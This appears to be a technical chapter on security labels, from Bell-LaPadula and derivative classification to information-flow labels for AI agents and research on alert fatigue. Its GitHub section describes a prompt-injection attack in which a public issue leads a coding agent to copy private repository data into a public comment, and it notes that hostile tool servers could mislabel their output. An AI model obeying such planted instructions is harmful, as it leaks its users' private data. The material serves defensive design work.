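Bell objected that changing labels was not a valid operation in his model, and McLean replied that its rules did not forbid it. The tranquility principle excludes System Z, provided the principle is part of the definition of security and not just a habit of the designers. But its strong form, where labels never change while the system is running, also excludes floating labels and the downgrading that message systems need. A weaker form, which allows changes that do not violate a stated policy, is more practical. However, someone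 then has to write a policy for when a label may be lowered, and the theorem does not help in writing it.

System Z is an artificial example, but a trusted process that downgrades whatever users ask it to would have much the same effect. The output's label would look correct, so every later check of it would pass.

### What the exemptions leave

If no program is exempt from the two access rules, even a malicious program cannot move information to a lower level by reading and writing files. Once some programs are exempt, the rules ensure only that any information moved down this way passes through one of them. In either case, the rules do not block covert channels, such as one program signalling to another by varying how busy it keeps the disk.

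The weaker guarantee is still useful. The macro in the booby-trapped document cannot copy Top Secret files directly into a Confidential one, and evaluators can concentrate on the few programs that can. However, the macro could hide secret text in a report that the user is about to submit for downgrading. The access rules do not prevent this, so only the exempt program and the person checking its output can stop the text from getting out.

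The remaining protection therefore depends on what the exempt programs do and how much work passes through them. A program that releases only a ship's name and arrival date, in a fixed format, is fairly easy to check, but a word processor that helps an analyst turn a Top Secret report into a Secret one is harder to check because any sentence might contain or imply Top Secret information. Landwehr doubted that anyone could build a completely general program for removing secrets from documents, though he expected automated methods for highly formatted information within a few years.

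Exempt code also tended to grow. A system's trusted computing base is the set of parts that must work correctly for the security policy to hold. When components accumulated too many labels to function, developers moved them into this base, which in some systems came to include much of the operating system, the windowing software and the database. Evaluation then cost more and provided less assurance. Even in ADEPT-50, where security controls made up about a tenth of the 50,000 instructions, Weissman admitted that his team had failed to confine the critical code to a few components.

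Exempt programs are also attractive targets. Fred Cohen demonstrated in the 1980s that a virus planted at the Unclassified level could spread to every level of a system enforcing Bell-LaPadula, because the model allows information to flow upwards. A virus that infected a downgrading program would gain that program's exemption.

The parts that did follow the rules were slow and took extra work to build. Early measurements that Landwehr collected suggested that KSOS-11, a secure system for running Unix programs, delivered about a tenth of the computing power of ordinary Unix on similar hardware. Cryptosmith cites an estimate from another project that high-assurance work added 26% to development labour. Customers then installed privileged programs that bypassed the enforcement mechanism, for example to turn highly classified intelligence into orders for combat units whose radios operated at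 Secret or below. According to Cryptosmith, this further reduced the defence community's interest in such products.

By 2020 most US government systems had stopped mixing security levels on one machine. They kept each network at a single level and moved data between networks through guarded gateways or one-way links. The exempt code is easier to find in this design because it sits at the gateways. But everyday work is less convenient, and some officials have turned to private messaging apps.

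### Derivative classification on paper

Paper documents inherit labels as well. When an official quotes, paraphrases or summarises classified material in a new document, US rules require the official to carry over the markings of the sources. This is called derivative classification. The whole document usually takes the level of the most highly classified information in it.

This is less restrictive than a high-water mark, because it depends on what went into the document, not everything the writer has read. An analyst who studies a Top Secret file in the morning can write an Unclassified lunch menu in the afternoon. Writers also mark individual paragraphs, so a colleague can quote an Unclassified paragraph from a Secret report without making the new document Secret. The system relies on people to judge which sources mattered, and ADEPT-50 could not make that judgement.

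People can also see when combined material needs a higher label than any of its sources. In Landwehr's example, a photograph of the Statue of Liberty and a caption giving the location of a secret weapon could each be Unclassified alone, but together they might be Top Secret. A join of the two labels would give Unclassified.

Most classification decisions are inherited from earlier ones. The Information Security Oversight Office, which monitors the US classification system, reported about 95 million derivative decisions for the 2012 fiscal year, compared with roughly 73,000 original ones. At that ratio, an excessive marking on one source could spread to many documents, though the figures do not show how many markings were wrong. In 2004 JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, judged the system no longer fit for purpose, partly because a document's classification depended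 more on the channels it circulated through than on the actual risk. The Public Interest Declassification Board, an official advisory body, concluded in 2012 that the government was keeping too many secrets for too long, and recommended replacing the three levels of classification with two. Under that proposal, new documents would still inherit the markings of their sources.

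## How labels spread through AI agents

A person who summarises several classified papers can judge which of them each sentence came from, but no one can yet do this reliably for a language model's output. In an AI agent, the model repeatedly reads its context (its instructions, the conversation and all tool results so far) and requests a tool call, such as a search or an email, whose result then joins the context. Anything in the context may affect anything the model writes next, and the effect need not be visible. For example, an agent that has read about a planned merger might decline a meeting without mentioning the merger. The safe default is therefore to apply the conservative merge to everything the agent has read.

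The software around the model keeps a single running label for the session, called the context label. It joins the label of each new tool result to the context label, then checks the agent's next action against the updated label. ADEPT-50 did much the same with its high-water mark, but an agent's label can rise much faster because the agent can open dozens of files, messages and web pages in a few minutes.

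### The email example with reader sets

Lists of permitted readers combine by intersection. In Microsoft's email example from June 2026, this is how the agent's reply came to be labelled "Alex only":

Priya's message with the sales figures: {Alex, Priya}  
Marco's message asking about them: {Alex, Marco}  
context after reading both: {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

Marco is not in the final set, so the agent cannot reply to him without approval. If Priya had copied Marco in, her message would have had the label {Alex, Priya, Marco}. The intersection would then have been {Alex, Marco}, and the agent could have replied to him without approval.

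The same label stops a reply to Priya, even one that only thanks her for her own figures, because she was not a reader of Marco's message. In a larger inbox, messages from two unconnected people are enough to reduce the set of readers to Alex alone.

The order in which the agent reads messages also affects what it can do. If it opens Marco's message first, its context label is {Alex, Marco}, and it can suggest a time for lunch before it opens Priya's. Nothing leaks, because the agent has not yet seen the figures. Microsoft suggests telling agents about labels and policies so that they can plan their steps to avoid being blocked. Kolluri and colleagues developed this idea in a planner called Prudentia.

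### Default labels on GitHub

In 2025 researchers demonstrated an attack on coding agents connected to GitHub, a site where programmers store code in repositories and discuss bugs in posts called issues. An attacker opens an issue in a public repository, asking for information from a private one. An agent working for someone with access to both reads the issue, fetches the private data and posts it as a public comment.

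Microsoft's remedy labels the agent's context for both trust and privacy. Once the agent has read the untrusted issue and the private data, its context becomes (untrusted, private), and the policy forbids posting to a public channel from that context. The programmer Simon Willison calls the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta". An agent that works only in public repositories, or only in private ones, can finish without interruption.

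According to Microsoft, files and issues from public repositories count as public and untrusted, while those from private repositories count as private and trusted. The documentation on pkg.go.dev for GitHub's labelling code gives more detailed rules, and it differs from Microsoft's account on private issues:

| What the agent reads | Trust | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| File in a public repository | untrusted | public |
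| File in a private repository | trusted | private |
| Issue in a public repository | untrusted | public |
| Issue in a private repository | untrusted | private |
| Branch names in a public repository | trusted | public |
| The user's own profile | trusted | private |
| Security alert in any repository | untrusted | private |

Whether private issues are labelled trusted affects ordinary work. Suppose a developer asks an agent to read a bug report in a private repository and then post a notice in a public one. With Microsoft's labels, the context is (trusted, private), and the policy against the lethal trifecta allows the post. With GitHub's, the context is (untrusted, private), and the agent has to stop. The stricter label makes sense if staff paste customers' messages into private issues, since one of those messages could contain an attack.

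Some harmless reads have the same effect. A user's profile is labelled private because it includes the number of private repositories the user owns, so an agent that looks up its user's profile and then reads one public issue has the same context label as the agent in the attack. Reading a single security alert produces the same label, so an agent that fixes a flaw in public code could not post the fix publicly without review. The label is cautious because an alert may contain a leaked password, but most fixes would not reveal one.

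Microsoft and GitHub have added experimental support for these labels to GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal. Users turn it on with the FIDES_IFC setting, named after FIDES, a Microsoft research design that can also hide untrusted data from the main model. Copilot CLI updates its context label after every tool result and attaches that label to its next call. In June 2026 it enforced policies only for selected tools on GitHub's server, so data could still leave by routes it did not cover.

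Developers can build similar checks into their own agents with Microsoft's Agent Framework, which attaches a label to each item of content (Microsoft, 2026). In one example, an agent that sorts GitHub issues reads an issue from an outsider. The model can still summarise or classify the issue, but the framework refuses to post a comment while any untrusted content remains in scope. If an agent's job includes answering outsiders, this rule would block its ordinary replies.

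### Labels in the Model Context Protocol

Labels also have to pass between the agent and its tools, which often come from different companies. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting the two. Microsoft's prototypes put labels in _meta, MCP's field for extra information. The agent sends labels with each tool call, and the tool returns labels with its result.

A label can apply to a whole tool call or to part of it. In Microsoft's sample call, an agent tries to post a message in a Teams channel. The call as a whole is labelled untrusted and public, but the message text is labelled trusted and readable by only two people. The policy looks up the channel's members and allows the post if all of them may read the text. Otherwise it leaves the decision to the user. The policy skips this check when the whole context is trusted, so it guards against injected instructions but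 not against the model's own mistakes.

Programs that do not recognise the labels ignore them. This keeps older software working, but a labelled result gets no protection if the receiving program does not check labels.

MCP already has simpler annotations, which describe a tool and not the data it returns. A server can mark a tool as read-only or as "closed-world", meaning it does not interact with outside entities. The official Model Context Protocol (2026) blog explains that the defaults are deliberately cautious. They treat a tool with no annotations as one that can change things, may be destructive and is open to the outside world. Many servers supply no annotations, and agents vary in how strictly they apply the defaults.

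Microsoft proposes using these annotations to infer labels for tools that do not supply their own. The software would assume that everything sent to a tool may appear in its result. It would label results untrusted if they come from open-world tools and private if they come from tools that require a login. Under these rules and MCP's defaults, a unit converter whose author forgot the annotations would return numbers labelled untrusted, and a single conversion would taint the session.

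Annotations can also be too lenient. A malicious server can describe a tool as read-only and have it delete files, so the protocol requires agents to distrust annotations unless they trust the server. Labels on results need the same caution, because a hostile server could mark its own output "trusted" and cause undertainting.

A tool's safety depends on what else is in the session, so even an accurate annotation cannot show whether the tool is safe. In the MCP blog's example, an email search becomes risky when the agent can also read hostile content and send data out. Engineers at GitHub and OpenAI have therefore drafted standard annotations for trust and sensitivity. Under the draft, sensitivity can rise during a session but never fall. In April 2026, Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* still listed the proposal as a draft and left open whether tool results should carry annotations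 at all.

### How soon a session becomes tainted

A simple model shows how quickly a context label can rise. Suppose each item an agent reads is untrusted with probability q, independently of the others. The context stays clean only if every item is trusted. For n items, the probability of that is (1 − q) multiplied by itself n times, so

P(tainted after n reads) = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q = 0.1 and n = 20, this is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Other values give:

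| Reads | 1% of items untrusted | 5% untrusted | 10% untrusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 23% | 41% |
| 20 | 18% | 64% | 88% |
| 50 | 39% | 92% | 99% |

When 10% of the items an agent reads are untrusted, a session of 20 reads includes 2 untrusted items on average, but the context is tainted for about 12 of the 20 reads because one untrusted item taints the rest of the session. If one untrusted item in 1,000 were hostile, about 0.2% of these sessions would include a hostile item, while 88% would be tainted.

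Real reads are not independent, so the share of tainted sessions can be lower than the formula gives. Suppose half of all sessions read no outside material, while in the other half 20% of items are untrusted. The overall average is still 10%, but only about 49% of 20-read sessions become tainted. The formula therefore fits an agent that mixes inside and outside material in every task better than a company whose agents mostly handle one or the other.

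By the same formula, splitting the 20 reads into five separate sessions of four lowers each session's chance of becoming tainted to 34%. This works only if the sessions are separate. An agent that carries notes from one session to the next has to carry their labels as well.

### How many times a label can tighten

A label cannot go on tightening for ever. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, a design that helps agents recover from blocked actions, prove an upper limit. They write a label as a pair (R, t), where R is the set of permitted readers and t is a trust level. Let U be the set of all possible readers and T the set of trust levels, numbered from 0 for the least trusted to |T| − 1 for the most trusted. Reading an item labelled (R′, t′) changes the context label to

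(R ∩ R′, min(t, t′))

We can give each label the score |R| + t, which is at most |U| + |T| − 1 at the start. Each time the label tightens, it loses at least one reader or one level of trust, so its score falls by at least 1. The score can never be negative, so the label can tighten at most |U| + |T| − 1 times.

With three possible readers (Alex, Priya and Marco) and two trust levels, the limit is 3 + 2 − 1 = 4 steps. The fourth step would remove Alex as a reader, which cannot happen while the agent reads only what he is allowed to read. The practical limit is therefore 3 steps, and one untrusted message addressed only to Alex would use all three at once.

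The limit does not determine when the changes happen, so a label may stay the same for 50 reads and tighten on the next. The label eventually settles, but it may settle at a point where the agent can do very little. Kravchenko and colleagues also prove that further reading never clears a block caused by low trust or a missing recipient. Someone has to approve the action, or another mechanism has to transform the data or keep the restrictive item out of the main context.

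GitHub's Agentic Workflows, which run agents automatically on repositories, keep an agent's trust label from falling by setting a minimum trust level in advance. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* explains that the agent can read only material that meets this minimum. The software judges trust by the author's relationship to the repository and by whether the content has become part of the main code. It removes anything below the minimum before it reaches the model and logs the removal. This resembles Biba's strict policy. An agent that only edits reviewed code may lose little, but one that handles bug reports from strangers needs a low minimum, or the filter will remove the reports.

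### Dividing work among several agents

Dividing a task among several agents, each with its own context, can also contain labels. If only the finance agent reads the accounts, the travel agent's label can stay low. But the agents have to exchange information, and labels travel with it. Gregory and colleagues simulated this in November 2026 to find out how much the arrangement of agents matters.

The model represents a task as a set of tool calls, some of which need the results of others. It assigns each call to one agent and marks some calls as sensitive. An agent gets a high label when it makes a sensitive call or receives information from an agent with a high label. The model uses only two labels and never lowers an agent's label.

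The simulation compared several ways of connecting the agents. In a mesh, every agent can contact every other directly. In a star, all information passes through a central agent, and in a ring, each agent can contact only its two neighbours. A hierarchy routes information through managers and a supervisor. Gregory and colleagues also tested five randomly connected networks and, as an ideal baseline, a network with exactly the direct links the task needs.

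Most of the experiments used 1,000 randomly generated tasks of 20 calls each. Because the order of calls affects how labels spread, the simulation sampled up to 10,000 orderings of each task. For every run it calculated

utility loss = high-sensitivity calls / all calls

A call counts as high-sensitivity if it introduces a high label or runs under one. Excess loss is the loss in a given network minus the loss in the ideal network for the same task. Suppose 4 of 20 calls introduce a high label and another 5 run under one. Then 9 of the 20 calls count as high-sensitivity, a loss of 45%. If the ideal network's loss is 40%, the excess loss is 5 percentage points.

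With five agents and four sensitive calls per task, the excess loss was about 5 points for the star, 4 for the hierarchy and 3 for the ring. The mesh matched the ideal network. In the star, the central agent gets a high label as soon as it forwards something sensitive. If it later forwards an ordinary calendar entry to the travel agent, the travel agent's label rises too. In a mesh, the finance agent can send its figures directly to the agent that needs them.

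Denser networks, which have a larger share of the possible direct links, almost always had lower utility losses (Spearman rank correlation of −0.96). Networks in which information had to take more steps tended to have higher losses, with a correlation of up to 0.87. These figures compare only nine networks, but the pattern is easy to explain because information that travels directly raises fewer labels along the way.

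The excess also grew with the length of the task. In a separate test with one sensitive call, Gregory and colleagues varied the number of calls from 4 to 20. As the number rose, networks missing any of the necessary direct links fell further behind the ideal.

With ten sensitive calls, the overall loss fell as the number of agents rose from 5 to 20, because the calls were spread over more separate contexts. But adding agents also creates more links to monitor. In a mesh, going from 5 agents to 20 increases the number of links from 10 to 190. The star, ring and hierarchy gain far fewer links, but their excess loss mostly grew. A random network that includes each possible link with a probability of 30% is a compromise, with about 70% fewer links than a mesh on average.

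Giving the sensitive tools to a few specialised agents, such as one that handles all banking, lowered the total loss in every network tested. Total loss is the measure that matters to a designer. The excess loss over the ideal network rose in networks that lacked some of its direct links, because grouping the tools helped the ideal network even more.

These results are useful for comparing designs, but they do not predict how many tasks would fail. Gregory and colleagues ran no language model, and their measure counts calls made under a high label, whether or not a policy would block them. If 10 of 20 calls are sensitive, the measured loss is at least 50%, even if all 20 calls are permitted. Even one blocked call can make a task fail if that call was meant to deliver the result.

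Labels may also spread further in real systems than in the model. In the model, work can move from one agent to another without carrying any context when two consecutive calls do not depend on each other. In a real system, a coordinating agent might read sensitive material before writing the next agent's instructions, which would then need the material's high label.

Even so, rearranging the network could remove only part of the loss in the simulation. When four of the 20 calls were sensitive, the networks differed by only a few points. Those four calls alone accounted for 20 points of loss, which came from the task itself and remained even in the ideal network.

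### Labelling smaller pieces

Designers could also try labelling parts of a context separately. A conventional program has variables and files that can carry labels, but a language model receives one long sequence of tokens (words and word fragments). Token boundaries do not show where one source ends and another begins. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests using boundaries that already exist, such as those between messages, or between the system's instructions, the user's requests and tool results. A web agent could instead label each passage with the site it came from.

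Each choice can still group data that should have different labels. One tool result may contain emails from ten senders, and one website may publish both its owner's text and strangers' comments. Smaller units avoid some of this mixing, but they don't settle how to label the model's output. If the model has read ten separately labelled passages and nobody knows which ones affected its answer, the answer still needs the join of all ten labels. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls the end point "label explosion", where every piece of data carries every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything.

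GitHub's labelling code gives an entire set of search results one label, so if any matching repository is private, the whole set is labelled private. According to the documentation on pkg.go.dev, this is because the agent can copy any of the results anywhere once they are in its context together. With separate labels, a developer might be tempted to release a "public" item that had arrived alongside private data.

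Only some of the resulting restrictions are unnecessary. *Sightline* (2026), a method for estimating which inputs affected a model's output, uses "label creep" only for labels from inputs that did not affect the output. Gregory and colleagues use the term for any steady rise in labels, even one caused by data the agent used. Labelling each item separately can remove the unnecessary restrictions only if the software can tell which items affected the output or can keep some items from the model.

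## Why people stop heeding alerts

When a label or a detector flags an action, a person often has to decide whether it may go ahead. Intrusion detectors, hospital monitors and web browsers have long depended on people in this way, with mixed results. When alerts are frequent and mostly false or unimportant, people pay less attention to them and respond less, which is called alert fatigue. This happens partly because even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alerts when harmful events are rare.

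### Why most alerts are false

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, used Bayes' rule to work out what share of alerts are true. Let b be the base rate, d the detection rate (the share of harmful events that raise an alert) and f the false-positive rate. Then

share of alerts that are true = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Axelsson's first example was a medical test for a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000. The test detects 99% of cases and wrongly flags 1% of healthy people. A security detector with the same error rates would do as follows on a million events, of which 100 are harmful:

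true alerts: 100 × 0.99 = 99  
false alerts: 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999  
share of alerts that are true: 99 / 10,098 = about 1%

Many people guess a much higher figure because they overlook the base rate, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Catching every harmful event would barely help, because it would add only one true alert. For half of the alerts to be true, the detector could raise only 99 false ones. That is a false-positive rate of about 0.0099%, or roughly 1 in 10,000, which is about as low as the base rate. The same calculation applies to approval prompts for AI agents if few of the actions are harmful.

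Axelsson considered a small computer network with 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. If the detector caught both intrusions and wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 harmless events, the security officer would receive about 100 false alarms a day and two true ones. Axelsson expected the officer to ignore every alarm. Studies of power stations, paper mills and ships suggested to him that most operators stop trusting a device well before half of its alarms are false, but nobody had tested this in intrusion detection.

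Later data from a working security team show a similar imbalance. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) analysed 115 million network alerts from a US supercomputing centre between 2018 and 2022. Only 0.01% were associated with successful attacks. The centre's nine-person security team faced 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, though software handled some of them automatically from 2020. If the nine had divided even the lower number over an eight-hour day, they would have had about 11 seconds for each alert. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research on automated sorting, still lists low base rates as a primary driver of alert fatigue.

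### Overload, habituation and distrust

People may fail to respond to alerts for three reasons, which call for different remedies. One is overload. Someone who has time for 50 alerts and receives 500 will leave most unread, however accurate they are. Sending fewer alerts or adding staff would help.

Habituation is a declining response to a repeated stimulus. People may stop noticing a familiar alert even when it is accurate and they have plenty of time to read it. Pausing the alert or changing its appearance may restore their attention.

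Someone who has checked 100 alarms and found 99 false has good reason to distrust the source and expect the next alarm to be false. A new colour scheme will not change that. Psychologists have found that people sometimes respond to alarms at about the rate at which the alarms are true, which is called probability matching. If one alarm in ten is true and nobody can tell which, a person who answers one in ten will miss about 90% of the real emergencies. Attackers can exploit this distrust. Axelsson cites advice from 1948 that the best time to get past an alarm system is during normal working hours, when guards are used to false alarms.

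The share of alerts that people dismiss doesn't show which process led them to do so, or how many of the dismissals were mistakes. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* reports that researchers have not agreed on how to measure alarm fatigue.

### Testing for overload and habituation

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) compared these explanations using the records of 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York. Between January 2010 and June 2013, the clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The median clinician accepted 19% of the reminders, while clinicians overall accepted fewer than 1% of the drug warnings.

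Clinicians' acceptance of reminders was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that the same clinician had already received for the same patient that year. Clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept reminders, which is evidence that the lower acceptance wasn't simply due to a shortage of time.

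Ancker and colleagues interpreted these results as overload, which they defined broadly to include the effort of telling useful alerts from useless ones. The effect of repeated reminders fits distrust at least as well, because clinicians seldom learn anything from seeing a reminder they have already considered. The study was observational, so differences between the clinicians' patients could also explain part of the pattern.

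Ancker and colleagues tested for habituation by tracking how often clinicians accepted six new reminders. If repetition alone made clinicians stop responding, acceptance should have peaked early and then fallen. Only a flu vaccination reminder for patients over 65 followed this pattern, probably because more patients had already been vaccinated by later in the season. The sample was small, however, and the clinicians were already used to thousands of similar messages. In another study that Ancker and colleagues cite, the response rate to alerts about clinical trial recruitment fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

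Brain imaging provides more direct evidence of habituation. For a 2018 paper, Anthony Vance and colleagues scanned people's brains and tracked their eye movements as they viewed security warnings over a five-day working week. Attention declined with repetition and recovered at least partly between days. Scans can't show whether people make worse decisions outside the laboratory, so the researchers also ran a three-week field experiment with permission warnings on phones, and found that people heeded the warnings less as the weeks passed.

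Evidence on whether the total number of alerts matters is less clear. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a review, describes a UK hospital study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported a greater loss of vigilance and dismissed more alerts than those who received fewer than 10. But in *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses*, a survey of 70 German nurses, those who worked more than eight days a month did not report significantly more fatigue than those who worked less. Days worked are only a rough guide to how many alarms a nurse hears, and neither study followed people over time.

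### How people learn which alerts to trust

Intensive-care staff have good reason to distrust monitor alarms. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alarm from 461 patients in five intensive-care units at the University of California, San Francisco during March 2013. There were 187 audible alarms per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. Four nurse-researchers reviewed 12,671 alarms that signalled one of six types of abnormal heart rhythm and found 88.8% were false.

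One patient, whose heartbeat gave a weak signal on most of the monitor's channels, accounted for 45% of the alarms that Drew and colleagues checked, so the overall figure is a poor guide to a typical bed. The share of false alarms also varied by type, from 32% for ventricular fibrillation, which can kill within minutes, to 97% for a slow ventricular rhythm. A nurse would therefore be wrong to treat all six types alike. The study counted alarms and not nurses' responses, so it shows why staff might stop trusting monitors but not how often they do.

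Browser warnings provide a better test because researchers have recorded what people did when they saw them. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, analysed more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Warnings about malware and phishing (fake sites that steal passwords) were almost always correct. Warnings about a site's security certificate, which is meant to prove its identity, could mean that someone was intercepting the connection, but often the site's owner had just set it up badly. The table gives the share of each warning that people clicked through:

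| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most people obeyed five of the six browser warnings, so users don't ignore warnings indiscriminately. In both browsers, they most often ignored the least reliable kind, as we would expect if they distrusted it. But the warnings also differed in wording and in the danger they described, so reliability may not be the whole explanation.

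Chrome users clicked through 82% of warnings about certificates from an unrecognised issuer, the most common certificate error, but only 57% of those about expired certificates. About half of the clicks came within 1.7 seconds for the common error, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates. Akhawe and Felt considered this a sign of warning fatigue. Some of these users may instead have been returning to a site they knew was safe.

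Repeat visits also complicate the comparison between browsers. Firefox remembered an exception by default, whereas Chrome repeated the warning on every visit. Suppose someone turns back from one faulty site but visits a second one nine times. In Firefox that person sees two warnings and clicks through one, a rate of 50%. In Chrome the same person sees ten warnings and clicks through nine, a rate of 90%.

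Akhawe and Felt suspected that people also disbelieved malware warnings about sites they trusted. If a well-known site loaded an advertisement from a dangerous address, Chrome displayed a malware warning for the whole page. Such disbelief may explain why the clickthrough rate for Chrome's malware warnings varied between 11% and 25% from week to week.

People can distrust alerts without feeling fatigued by them. One hospital worker interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said, "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue". That person would still miss a true alert. People may also welcome better alerts. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* covered 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors, of which 30 reported negative effects such as interruptions and extra work, but 14 reported positive effects.

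### Correct alerts that nobody needs

Many alerts correctly describe something harmless, which gives security analysts another reason to dismiss them. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) surveyed 20 and interviewed 21 practitioners from security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's systems for attacks. In the survey, 14 people agreed that their tools often produced false positives and 2 disagreed. The title comes from one interviewee, who estimated that 99% of the team's alarms were false but added that they still had to look at them.

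The interviews showed that many of these "false positives" were benign triggers, alerts that correctly match a rule but have a legitimate explanation. One customer sold furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a command that deletes part of a database, so every sale set off an alarm for a database attack. The analysts could not turn off the rule because it might also catch a real attack.

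At the supercomputing centre, Yang and colleagues classified 49% of alerts as benign triggers and at least another 27% as failed attacks. A detector that recognised the same patterns more accurately would still raise these alerts. To remove them, someone has to tell the system what is normal for that organisation or which attacks do not matter. Information-flow labels have the same limitation, as with the sales figures that Alex was willing to share.

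The analysts whom Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed valued rules that they had written for their own network and that combined evidence from several sources. They had less respect for commercial products whose alarms came with no explanation. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026), 12 employees of one centre assessed real alarms and were right in 83% of cases, although they could rarely justify their answers correctly. An analyst who dismisses most alarms may therefore be doing the job well.

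The remaining mistakes can still be serious. In 2013 a security tool at the US retailer Target detected malware that attackers had installed to steal customers' card data. Staff in Bangalore passed the alert to the security team in Minneapolis, which did nothing.

### Showing fewer alerts

Removing false alerts usually removes some true ones too, but it can still stop more harm overall, as the laxer rule did in the earlier example. If a change hides 5% of true alerts, the response rate for the rest must rise by slightly more than 5% of its previous value to make up for the loss. For example, a team that used to act on 60% of true alerts would need to act on just over 63% of those it still sees.

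Tiered systems interrupt people only for the most serious alerts. The monitors in Drew and colleagues' study already had four tiers, from continual beeping for a crisis to a silent text message, and still produced 187 audible alarms per bed per day. After the study, the hospital moved alarms for one fairly harmless heart rhythm to the silent tier. The monitors had raised 4,361 of these alarms in a month, of which 224 were true. Silencing them makes staff more likely to overlook the true ones, but treatment guidelines did not recommend treating that rhythm, and none of the alarms had accompanied a cardiac or respiratory arrest. In any tiered system, staff may miss a serious case that the system grades too low. The review of medication alerts mentioned above found tiering feasible, but only in single-site studies.

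Monitors can also wait before sounding an alarm. Drew and colleagues examined 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and sometimes fatal heart rhythm, after excluding one patient whose implanted device stopped each episode. In 143 cases the episode lasted less than 10 seconds. A 10-second delay would have prevented these alarms but kept those for all 12 episodes that lasted at least 30 seconds, all of which were life-threatening. A 30-second delay would have prevented 13 more alarms, but it would also have delayed the response to a cardiac arrest by half a minute.

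Ancker and colleagues recommend reducing repeat alerts for the same patient. In their data, clinicians who had dismissed a first reminder dismissed 88% of the repeats, so suppressing all of those repeats would also have removed the 12% that clinicians accepted. For drug warnings, clinicians accepted about 0.1% of such repeats. These figures count acceptances, not harm prevented, and a single drug warning could matter a great deal.

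Google applies a stricter test to automated checks for mistakes in its programmers' code. Its engineers count a warning as an "effective false positive" if the programmer takes no useful action, even if the warning is correct. Checks shown during code review are supposed to keep these below 10%, and Google can switch off a check that programmers keep marking as unhelpful. This reduces correct warnings about harmless code as well as detector errors. However, switching off a check also removes its useful warnings, along with warnings about real bugs that programmers fail to recognise or do not consider worth fixing.

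This standard would be hard for attack detectors to meet. If 1 in 10,000 cases is an attack and a detector catches 99% of attacks, its false-positive rate would have to be about 0.0011% for 90% of its alerts to be true. A detector that falls far short of this may still be worth keeping, because one missed attack can do much more harm than an ordinary bug.

### Changing how a warning looks

Varying a warning's appearance doesn't hide any alerts, and there is good evidence that it reduces habituation. In experiments by Vance and colleagues, warnings that changed their look held people's attention better than identical ones, and phone users who saw the changing versions were still heeding them at a higher rate after three weeks. But variation doesn't give overloaded people more time or distrustful people more reason to believe the warning, so the harmful cases they dismiss for those reasons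 still get through.

In 2014 Google redesigned Chrome's certificate warning to make the safe option more prominent, and the share of people who followed the advice rose from 37% to 62%. Making a warning harder to dismiss may help less. Akhawe and Felt found that Chrome users bypassed malware warnings more often than Firefox users did, even though it took two clicks in Chrome and one in Firefox. They suggested that people decide once and then click as many times as they need to.

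### Ranking alerts by their causal history

Security teams can also keep every alert and decide which ones to investigate first. *NODOZE* (Hassan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) ranks alerts by how unusual the events connected to them are. The system builds a graph of the programs, files and network connections linked to an alert, then uses records of past activity to score how rare each event is.

Suppose two alerts report that a command shell (a program that runs typed commands) has downloaded a file. In one case, a scheduled maintenance script started the shell. In the other, a document attached to an email did. A simplified calculation multiplies the past frequency of each step:

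maintenance: 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.648  
email attachment: 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.00045

The second history is much rarer, so that alert goes to the top of the list even though the final event is the same.

These graphs can suffer from a form of overtainting called dependency explosion. A web browser may run for days, reading thousands of pages and writing hundreds of files. If the records do not show which page led to which file, a cautious tool has to link each file to everything the browser read before writing it. This is another conservative merge, and it can leave an analyst with thousands of irrelevant links. NoDoze makes the graph easier to read by focusing on the most unusual paths, but it may leave out an ordinary-looking path that contributed to the attack.

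Ranking keeps every alert, but analysts with time only for the top of the list will miss the rest. Attacks built from common steps are the most likely to be missed. *Cutting the Fuse* (2025), which presents a rival method, argues that tools such as NoDoze work poorly against attackers who use a system's own legitimate commands. An attacker might also repeat an action until it no longer looks rare. Axelsson noted this weakness in earlier detectors that learn what is normal.

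Building a causal graph for every alert takes computing time. *Carbon Filter* (2024) avoids this by grouping alerts with similar command lines and looking for outliers within each group. It can sort about 5,500 alerts per second on one machine. Because it does not trace the events that led to a command, it may miss an attack in which only those events are suspicious and the command itself looks ordinary.

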